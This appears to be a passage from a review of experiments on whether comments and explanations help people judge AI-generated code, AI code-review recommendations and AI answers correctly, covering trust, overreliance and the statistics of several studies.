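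Participants probably didn't use comments as a complete substitute for the code. If most of them had, the effects of comments would have differed sharply between correct and incorrect assertions, but they didn't. Participants also took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none, which fits this interpretation. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that participants spent the extra time comparing the comment with the assertion.

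### Why accurate comments didn't expose wrong assertions

An accurate comment on an incorrect assertion states the mistake, but a reader can easily miss it. For the incorrect `common` assertion, such a comment might read, "The result must be the sorted list of values from the first list that also occur in the second, and that occur exactly once in the result." This sounds very similar to the function's own description, which asks for "sorted unique common elements". To find the fault, a reader has to consider what happens when the first list contains a value twice, and the comment gives no more reason to do so than the code does.

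A paraphrase like this mainly helps people who can't read the code, and these participants could read Python. It also gives no hint that anything is wrong, whereas AutoSD's trace for the incorrect BIP002 patch at least showed a series of failed hypotheses.

A study of formal rules supports this explanation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules would guarantee that a team won a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants saw the rules as a logical formula, a decision tree or plain English. They tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. They were better at recognising valid rules than rules that allowed the team to lose, and were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan instead of checking whether any permitted plan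 could lose, a habit that putting the rules into English doesn't correct.

The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues may also have hidden a benefit of accurate comments. Every participant saw a mix of comment types, and three of the four types were inaccurate. Participants who noticed a few mismatches had good reason to distrust the other comments, including the accurate ones. Comments from a tool that was nearly always accurate might help more, but reviewers might also be less likely to check the rare ones that were wrong.

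Accurate comments did help in a different task. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *VIVERRA*, added comments to C programs, basing the comments on assertions that a formal verification tool had checked. They asked crowdworkers ten multiple-choice questions about what the programs did. At least 20 people answered each question with comments and another 20 without. Comments raised accuracy on eight of the ten questions. On one, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

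Wu and colleagues built each question around one of the verified assertions, so the comments contained the relevant facts. The crowdworkers needed to know what the code did, and a true description supplied that. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had to decide whether the code did what it should, so they also needed to know its intended behavior, which a true description of the code does not supply. The GenProg documentation in Fry and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation.

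### How people found the errors

To see how programmers reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table above. Seven were professionals. Each person saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments, which gave 50 verdicts.

In 31 of the 50, people began with the function's description or the comment and then read the code to confirm what they expected. They started from the code in only seven. The researchers identified five strategies for reaching a verdict, and people often combined them:

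| Strategy | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Matched each requirement in the description to a part of the assertion |
| Logic walk-through | Followed the data through the assertion step by step |
| Positive example | Worked through a case that the assertion accepts |
| Negative example | Worked through a case that the assertion rejects |
| Intuition | Judged that it looked right or wrong without a systematic check |

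Clause comparison works well when the error is a missing requirement. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` failed to check that the inputs were integers, and one participant noticed that it was "entirely missing the integer criterion". Five of the assertions for these functions had been easy in the main experiment, with at least 75% of answers right, and for four of those five everyone in the think-aloud study used clause comparison at least once. In the main experiment, people also did better on assertions that contained type checks or arithmetic equalities, which are easy to match to a description. (This was one of several exploratory comparisons.)

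The same strategy fails on `common`. The description asks for elements that are shared, sorted and unique, and the incorrect assertion has a part that seems to handle each requirement, so a reader who checks them one by one finds nothing missing. The fault is in how the parts work together, and an accurate comment on the assertion still seems to match the description.

If a person can find a negative example, meaning a correct output that the assertion rejects, the assertion is certainly wrong. People used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. People only occasionally looked for a negative example without such a suspicion, so faulty assertions that looked fine usually didn't get this check. One participant who did look thought an assertion seemed right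 but added, "let me think if I can break this".

Seven of the 12 verdicts that relied partly on intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes, because people may fall back on intuition when an assertion is too hard to analyse.

The paper's counts also imply that these ten people did far better than the participants in the main experiment. They gave 11 wrong verdicts and 29 verdicts of "incorrect", so they must have caught 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions (80%) and accepted 15 of the 20 correct ones (75%). In the main experiment, the average rates for the same five functions were 49% and 66%. The comparison isn't a fair test of thinking aloud, because the ten were a separate group, knew that someone was listening and saw only exact comments. But it suggests that programmers can find many of these faults when something makes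 them reason step by step.

Concrete examples might be a more practical way to prompt that reasoning. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs and shows the user a test that some of them pass and others fail. The user says whether the test's expected output is right, and the tool discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer. Lahiri illustrates this with the same shared-elements task. In one test, the expected output for the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] is [2, 2], which a user who wants no repeats can reject at a glance.

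In an experiment with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-generated code that the programmers evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%, according to Lahiri. Fakhoury and colleagues report that it also reduced mental effort. Part of the gain in correct evaluations could come from TiCoder discarding some programs, which changes the ones people evaluate, so the result doesn't show how much a concrete example helps on its own.

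For the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, software could look for such examples by running each assertion on the trusted function with many inputs. A patch reviewer has no trusted program to run, so a tool could show a case where the old and new code behave differently, but the reviewer would have to decide which behaviour is right.

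## Three levels of explanation in AI-assisted code review

Gao and colleagues studied explanations that came with an AI reviewer's recommendations, rather than with machine-written code as in the experiments discussed so far. The AI recommended accepting or rejecting changes proposed by contributors to an open-source project, and participants made the decisions. They trusted the AI most when they saw its longest explanations, but followed it most often when they saw shorter ones. All of its recommendations were sound, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people catch a bad recommendation.

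A repair tool's explanation normally supports accepting its patch, so a person who readily accepts code looks the same as one who readily follows the tool. An AI reviewer explains a verdict, which can also be a rejection, as it was for five of the nine changes in this experiment. A participant who accepted every change would have agreed with the AI only four times. High agreement must therefore come from following the AI or from judging the changes well, and these are hard to tell apart.

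### How the AI produced its reviews

GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, wrote the reviews in two phases. In the first, it received the added and removed lines, commented on them, and recommended accepting or rejecting the change. Gao and colleagues prompted it to comment before giving a recommendation, which makes the recommendation more likely to match the comments. They acknowledge that the comments may still not reflect what led the model to its recommendation.

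In the second phase, the model expanded on its own comments. For each one it identified the relevant code, explained how that code supported the comment, and said how much the point mattered to the recommendation. Participants saw different amounts of this output:

| Condition | What participants saw | Average length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | "Accept" or "reject" below the code | None |
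| Comments | The recommendation, with 5 to 10 review comments beside the code | 320 words |
| Inline explanations | The recommendation and comments, with highlighted code that revealed a further explanation when the participant pointed at it | About 790 words |

The comments covered matters such as variable names, documentation, error handling and correctness. The inline condition added text, highlighting and a new way of reading the explanation at once, so the experiment can't show which of these caused any difference from comments alone.

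### The nine code changes

Gao and colleagues took nine pull requests, each changing fewer than 55 lines, from a popular collection of algorithms written in Python. The project had accepted four and rejected five, and the researchers treated those decisions as the right answers.

These were ordinary proposals, and at least one of them didn't repair a bug. GitHub's *Improved Equilibrium Index of an Array* shows an "easy" change that the project accepted. The function finds the position in a list where the numbers to the left and right have the same sum. Simplified, the main change was:

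```python
# Before
def equilibrium_index(arr, size):
    for i in range(size):
        total_sum -= arr[i]

# After
def equilibrium_index(arr):
    for i, value in enumerate(arr):
        total_sum -= value
```

The new version no longer takes the list's length as an argument, since Python can compute it. This is tidier, but any code that still passes the length will now fail. A careful reviewer could reject the change for that reason, and the experiment would count the rejection as a mistake.

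### The participants and the order of the tasks

In May 2025, Gao and colleagues recruited 34 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them knew some Python, but only 16 described themselves as software developers of some kind. Each participant judged all nine changes, with one easy, one medium and one hard change in each condition. That gave 102 decisions per condition.

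Participants also had to type a reason for each decision. The researchers added this requirement because some people had rushed through a pilot. At least one person still finished the whole study in 4 minutes and 10 seconds, and the researchers excluded nobody.

They randomised the order of the conditions and tasks, and which changes appeared in which condition. But their program shuffled the sets of changes by sorting them with a random result for each comparison, which doesn't make every order equally likely. With three items and a simple insertion sort, for instance, the item that starts last stays last half of the time instead of a third of the time.

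Some changes therefore appeared more often in one condition than in another. Gao and colleagues say they can't rule out that this caused some of the differences between conditions. A regression that accounted for each change's difficulty could have reduced the problem, but they compared participants' averages instead.

### Trust, agreement and time

After each set of three reviews, participants used a five-point scale to rate the AI on seven statements about trust. Agreement was the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation.

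| Outcome | Recommendation only | Comments | Inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.67% (68 of 102) | 89.22% (91 of 102) | 77.45% (79 of 102) |
| Average time per review | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, found significant differences in trust (p = 0.0006) and agreement (p = 0.0003) but not in time (p = 0.57). Gao and colleagues then compared the conditions in pairs and applied a Bonferroni correction:

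| Comparison | Trust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inline explanations against recommendation only | p < 0.001 | p = 0.23 |
| Comments against recommendation only | p = 0.14 | p < 0.001 |
| Inline explanations against comments | p = 0.28 | p = 0.063 |

Some explanation was better than none for both trust and agreement, though the firm evidence for each comes from a different condition. The claim that inline explanations raised trust while lowering agreement is more surprising, but it depends on the last row, where neither difference is significant. The difference in agreement is 12 decisions out of 102.

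The result for trust also varied across individual statements. Explanations significantly affected how confident participants felt in the AI, how reliable they thought it was, whether they thought it could outperform a novice, and whether they liked using it for decisions. The last effect (p = 0.0115) would not remain significant after a correction for testing seven statements. But the conditions didn't differ significantly on the statement closest to a decision to follow advice, which was about feeling safe relying on the AI for correct answers (p = 0.077).

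Trust and agreement could plausibly diverge, since a participant might find a detailed reviewer impressive and still disagree with it about a particular change. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) separates trust, an attitude that questionnaires can measure, from reliance, which is behaviour. A survey of experiments, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), reports mismatches between the two in several studies. When students judged GenProg repairs for Ryan and colleagues, the label that raised trust ratings didn't significantly change how many repairs they would use.

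Explanations don't always raise trust, either. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge worked with an AI to block malicious internet domains. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust and performed no better. Roch and colleagues suggest that these people had their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's decision boundaries made them doubt it. Expertise might explain why this result differs from Gao and colleagues', but the two experiments also used different tasks and explanations.

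### What the review times suggest

Participants took about as long to review a change with no explanation as one with hundreds of words of explanation. The comments would take about 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed. Someone who read them all and took the average 148 seconds would have had little more than a minute left for the code. Participants in the recommendation-only condition had all 164 seconds for the code. The comments may have helped people understand the code faster, or people may have checked less of it themselves.

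In the inline-explanation condition, the comments and extra text came to at least 645 words per change, which would take about 160 seconds to read. Half of the reviews in that condition took 130 seconds or less, so many participants must have skimmed or skipped part of the text. Some may have opened few of the inline explanations.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) also found no time savings in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They asked 29 developers to find problems in short programs, working unaided, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that listed every problem the researchers had planted. Neither review raised the developers' confidence. The researchers attribute the lack of time savings to the work of interpreting each comment and checking it against the code.

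### The reasons participants gave

Three researchers sorted the 306 written reasons into categories. Of these reasons, 55% concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and readability was the most common specific reason for both accepting and rejecting changes. Correctness came second overall and was the reason people gave most often for overriding the AI. Agreement among the researchers was acceptable (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76) but below the 0.80 that such studies usually aim for.

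Participants rarely mentioned the AI. They did so 11 times with inline explanations, 9 times with comments and never with the recommendation alone. They gave no specific reason 13 times when they saw only the recommendation, compared with 9 times with comments and 8 times with inline explanations.

Only participants in the inline condition questioned the AI's reasoning in their responses. One of them accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, and wrote that "the argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it". They couldn't have noticed this contradiction from the verdict alone.

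### Did fuller explanations prompt more questioning?

Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail makes a recommendation look credible but also gives a reviewer more to object to. They hypothesize, for later experiments to test, that trust keeps rising with the level of detail while agreement peaks somewhere in the middle.

The participant who spotted the mismatch did what the hypothesis predicts, but little else supports it. Participants disagreed with the AI 23 times with inline explanations and 11 times with comments. Only 11 responses in the inline condition mentioned the AI, and at least one of those sided with it, so at most 10 of the 23 disagreements can have come with a written objection to the AI's reasoning. Other participants may have questioned the reasoning without saying so, but the short review times suggest that many weren't studying the explanations closely.

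Gao and colleagues recognise that distraction could also have caused the drop in agreement. Participants may have concentrated on the highlighted code and paid less attention to the comments, which had seemed persuasive on their own. Tufano and colleagues give some support for this, since their developers concentrated on the places that the supplied review pointed to instead of searching the rest of the program. With ChatGPT's reviews, the developers reported more minor problems than when they worked unaided, but the number of serious problems they reported didn't increase. The experiment didn't vary the amount of explanation, though, so it shows that comments steer attention but not that adding more of them weakens their influence.

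Participants may also have become more willing to accept code. They cited improved readability as a reason for accepting a change most often in the inline condition, and harm to readability as a reason for rejecting one most often with comments alone. If inline explanations made people approve more changes, agreement with the AI would have fallen on the five changes it recommended rejecting. The faulty shuffle could also have produced this pattern of reasons by placing more of the acceptable changes in the inline condition. Separate agreement rates for accept and reject recommendations would help to settle this, but the paper gives only overall rates.

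The difference between the two explained conditions could well be due to chance also, since it wasn't significant after correction. The evidence doesn't favour questioning over these alternatives.

The AI's recommendation matched the project's decision on all nine changes, so by the experiment's own standard, every disagreement with the AI was an error. Gao and colleagues say that the extra disagreement might reflect better-calibrated trust. If participants did question the AI more, it didn't help them here, because they received no bad advice and questioning would be useful only if it also led people to reject bad advice.

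### Agreement with advice that was always right

The researchers checked the recommendations by hand to keep their quality constant, so that only the explanation varied. This makes sense for a study of trust, but without any bad advice the experiment can't show whether explanations improve reviewers' judgment or just make them more likely to defer. The crossed design in the opening section would distinguish the two.

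The experiment also had no condition without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that participants agreed least with bare recommendations because they mistrusted them. But these participants might have matched the project's decision just as often, 67% of the time, without any recommendation. If so, the AI's advice had no overall effect on them unless it came with comments.

The usual way to deal with this problem is to have people make a decision before seeing the AI's advice and then let them revise it, as in 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. This separates people who switched to the AI's answer, and so clearly responded to it, from those who had already given that answer and may not have needed the advice. Gao and colleagues' participants saw the recommendation alongside the code from the start, so their agreement combines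 both cases.

Gao and colleagues suggest short comments for teams that want quick decisions that match the AI's, and fuller explanations for teams that want more deliberate decisions. But review times didn't differ significantly, and a team should want high agreement only if the AI is usually right. If short comments make people more likely to follow an AI reviewer as lenient as those Shen and colleagues tested, more bugs will get through.

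### The proposed follow-up

Gao and colleagues propose a larger 2 × 3 experiment that would cross correct and flawed recommendations with the three levels of explanation. It would show whether fuller explanations make people more selective or just less inclined to follow the AI.

Suppose that agreement with correct advice again falls from 89% with comments to 77% with inline explanations, and that people follow 60% of flawed advice when they see only comments. If inline explanations reduce that 60% to 48%, people are following all advice less, and d′, which measures how well they tell good advice from bad, falls from 0.97 to 0.79. If inline explanations reduce it to 30%, d′ rises to 1.26, and the extra disagreement is worthwhile.

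Gao and colleagues recognise that such an experiment would need many more decisions. If half of the advice were flawed, measuring how much the 12-point drop differs between good and bad advice would take about four times as many decisions as measuring the drop itself with the same precision.

Recruiting enough people is feasible. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) had 385 participants review code that came with a correct or incorrect suggested revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, while labelling a revision as human or AI work had no significant effect. The experiment didn't vary explanations.

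The result would also depend on whether the flawed recommendations were a model's genuine mistakes or were produced by instructing it to defend the wrong verdict. Explanations produced on instruction might contain contradictions that genuine mistakes lack, or they might be more persuasive. Genuine mistakes would better represent what reviewers face at work, but collecting enough of them takes longer.

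## When explanations reduce reliance on wrong AI answers and when they increase it

Gao and colleagues propose an experiment that attaches explanations to both good and bad advice. Researchers have already run this kind of experiment on other AI output, asking people to judge quiz answers, logic questions, mazes and factual claims. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers in some of these experiments and fewer in others.

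There are three main accounts of why explanations sometimes reduce reliance on wrong AI answers and sometimes increase it. The persuasion account is that even bad reasons make an answer more believable. The checking-effort account is that explanations help when they make checking an answer much easier than solving the problem, and that people otherwise tend to skip the check. The content account is that a coherent explanation of a wrong answer misleads people, while a visible flaw or an opposing argument in the explanation makes them more careful. More than one account can be true, because the same explanation might persuade one reader and help another check the answer.

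### Heuristic and systematic processing

Alarcon, Ryan and other researchers who study trust in code use the heuristic–systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed in the 1980s to explain persuasion. In heuristic processing, people judge by simple cues, such as who wrote the code or how tidy it looks. In systematic processing, they examine the content, for example by tracing what the code does. Systematic processing takes more effort, so people stop once they feel as confident as the decision seems to require. People can do both at once, and a good first impression can affect how they read the details.

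The "security tool" label in Papotti and colleagues' experiment could work only as a cue, but an explanation can also give reviewers claims to test against the patch. Reviewers who test those claims might find a mistake, while those who take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of careful work will feel confident sooner and may read less of the code.

### Explanations as persuasion

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 online workers, about 100 per condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to how well people did alone.

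Some participants worked without AI, and the rest saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, with or without an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words or a telling phrase. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

On average, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for example, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

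Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The LSAT explanations were also an unusually severe test. A researcher wrote them all, arguing for every wrong option in the same style as for the right ones. These deliberate defences may be more convincing than the explanation a tool gives for its own wrong answer.

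*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, the 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Every participant saw answers with and without explanations, and with and without links to sources. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages using the formulas in the opening section.

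| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

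Explanations lowered c by about 0.25 whether or not sources were present. They raised d′ slightly without sources and lowered it slightly with them. This pattern is close to outcome B in the opening section, where reviewers accept more patches, both correct and wrong. Explanations also raised confidence by similar amounts for correct answers (from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7) and wrong ones (from 4.92 to 5.47).

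Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between those effects was significant (p = 0.002). Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this gap may be due to other differences between people who click and people who don't.

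Participants' comments suggest that they used both kinds of processing. Twenty-eight wrote that they went against the AI when it gave no explanation, treating the explanation as a cue. Forty-five wrote that they did so when its answer conflicted with the sources, which required comparing the two.

A later fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found no increase in overreliance when it added explanations. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. People who reported relying more on the AI also made more use of the explanations. Explanations may be less persuasive when people read the evidence themselves, though the study doesn't establish that this is why overreliance didn't increase.

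### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People can solve a problem themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, and they weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the original problem, they have little reason to change strategy.

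Suppose, as a made-up example, that a reviewer expects one patch in five to be wrong, and that catching a wrong patch saves an hour of later work. A check that always finds the fault then saves an average of 12 minutes per patch. If an explanation cuts the time for that check from 20 minutes to 5, checking becomes worthwhile. But if only one patch in 20 is wrong, the check saves an average of only 3 minutes, so even the 5-minute version takes more time than it saves. As repair tools improve, explanations may have to make checking even faster to keep reviewers looking for mistakes.

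To test their argument, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, the maze also showed the AI's proposed path as a highlighted line. When the suggestion was wrong, this line passed through a wall.

Checking a highlighted path takes much less work than solving a large maze. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions on 50 by 50 mazes. The estimated difference there was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If the scale is log-odds, as the sizes of the paper's other estimates suggest, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without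 the path.

People's overall accuracy on the large mazes also rose, which suggests they weren't just rejecting more suggestions of every kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues hadn't planned that accuracy comparison in advance, though.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When a list of directions ("left, up, right") replaced the line, people accepted more wrong suggestions, about as many as with no explanation. Both showed the same path, but the list took more effort to follow. In a small exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

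A group of 114 people working on large mazes also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This supports the idea that people decide how much checking is worth doing.

However, the mazes were an ideal case for explanations. Every wrong path contained an error that anyone could see, and a valid path proved that the exit was right. An explanation of a patch rarely proves anything so directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a related argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations seldom improve joint human and AI performance because they don't help people verify answers. The paper finds that making errors easier to detect requires outside information suited to the subject.

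Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to explain Bansal and colleagues' results. They suggest that the reviews were too easy for explanations to save effort, and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also used LSAT questions, with ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model, and some of Bansal and colleagues' expert explanations. They assigned 80 students evenly to four conditions. The AI was right on six of the ten questions.

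| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations seem to have helped with both correct and wrong answers, which the persuasion account would not predict. The improvement in overall accuracy is clearly significant, but the evidence on wrong answers is less certain. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovering from errors as for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake.

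This result suggests that a more capable model can write useful explanations even when some of its answers are wrong. Participants rated the model's explanations clearer than the experts', so the model's may have been easier to check. The model was also explaining its own answers, whereas Bansal and colleagues had deliberately written arguments for wrong ones. The experiment can't show which of these differences, if either, explains the result.

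On visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, but accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in a different task. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

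### Convincing mistakes and opposing arguments

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge claims from Wikipedia as true or false. Each person judged 20 claims under one of five conditions, with 16 people per condition. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023, wrote the explanations and gave the correct verdict for 78% of the claims.

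The table shows participants' accuracy separately for claims where ChatGPT's ordinary, one-sided explanation gave the right verdict and claims where it gave the wrong one. Each claim is either true or false, so participants who were wrong when ChatGPT was wrong had agreed with it. The percentages can therefore also be used to estimate d′ and c.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | d′ | c |
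|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

(Participants who saw only the claim, only the passages, or both arguments didn't see ChatGPT's one-sided verdict. For them, d′ and c describe agreement with a verdict they hadn't seen.)

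Participants who saw ChatGPT's explanation were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing. Some of this effect may come from ChatGPT's verdict rather than its explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two because no participant saw the verdict alone. Adding explanations to the Wikipedia passages changed sensitivity (d′) very little but clearly shifted response bias (c) towards agreeing with ChatGPT, much as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

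Participants took about one minute per claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% with explanations and 73% with passages. Someone who measured only speed and overall accuracy would therefore prefer the explanations and miss how badly wrong ones misled people.

Si and colleagues tried to reduce this harm by having ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. People's accuracy on claims ChatGPT had judged incorrectly rose from 35% with the one-sided explanation to 56% with both arguments, but their accuracy on claims it had judged correctly fell from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant. The values of d′ are almost identical, so the opposing arguments seem to have made people less ready to follow ChatGPT without helping them tell its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

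With the same changes in accuracy, showing both sides would give more right answers overall only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. At ChatGPT's actual 78%, it would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

Arguments for and against a claim can contain false statements. For a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the wrong ranking, while its opposing argument gave the correct one, fifth. Readers couldn't tell from the two arguments which number was right. In other cases ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side, so both arguments supported the same answer, which gave participants a useful clue.

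People also caught mistakes when a single explanation contradicted itself. Participants gave this reason for 40.7% of their correct rejections of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, more often than any other reason. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. One explanation in their study said that more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and they belonged to different questions from the consistent ones, so the questions may account for some of the gap.

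*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested opposing arguments more directly by showing every participant the AI's answer. High-school graduates, 25 per condition, judged answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. All of them earned a bonus for each accurate judgment.

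| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

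Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Its d′ was at least as high as the two-sided explanation's, and overall accuracy was 60.4% for both.

Participants accepted both correct and wrong answers less often when they saw arguments for and against the answer than when they saw only the argument for it. This agrees with the change in threshold in Si and colleagues' experiment. However, the paper's main results include no significance tests, and chance could easily explain differences of this size.

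Participants who saw full traces judged answers more accurately when they found the traces unhelpful. They accepted 35.6% of those answers and judged 66.7% of them accurately. When they found the traces helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% accurately. Reviewers of BIP002, the wrong patch that AutoSD explained badly, showed a similar gap between how much they liked the explanation and how well they judged the patch.

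### Business users with reasons to distrust the AI

Warning people and paying them to find mistakes should prevent overreliance if it comes only from too much trust or too little motivation. Virk and Liu (2025) did both in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, which asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight data analyses by Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Participants read plain-language descriptions of each analysis without seeing the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers each received a $6 bonus on top of $8 pay.

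Participants found a variety of real flaws, but no flaw was caught by everyone, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise if a company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. In another task, the AI considered only the levels of advertising and other factors that the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although noticing this required no technical knowledge.

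Virk and Liu then gave 18 other professionals new versions of the analyses, broken into clear steps. For half of the tasks, the text also suggested two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing mistake when they saw the steps alone, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are too small to establish which format works better.

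The researchers had checked that the descriptions matched the code, so participants read accurate accounts of flawed work. Participants were more likely to notice an explicit mistake than an omission from the analysis. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had similar difficulty when an accurate comment described a wrong assertion.

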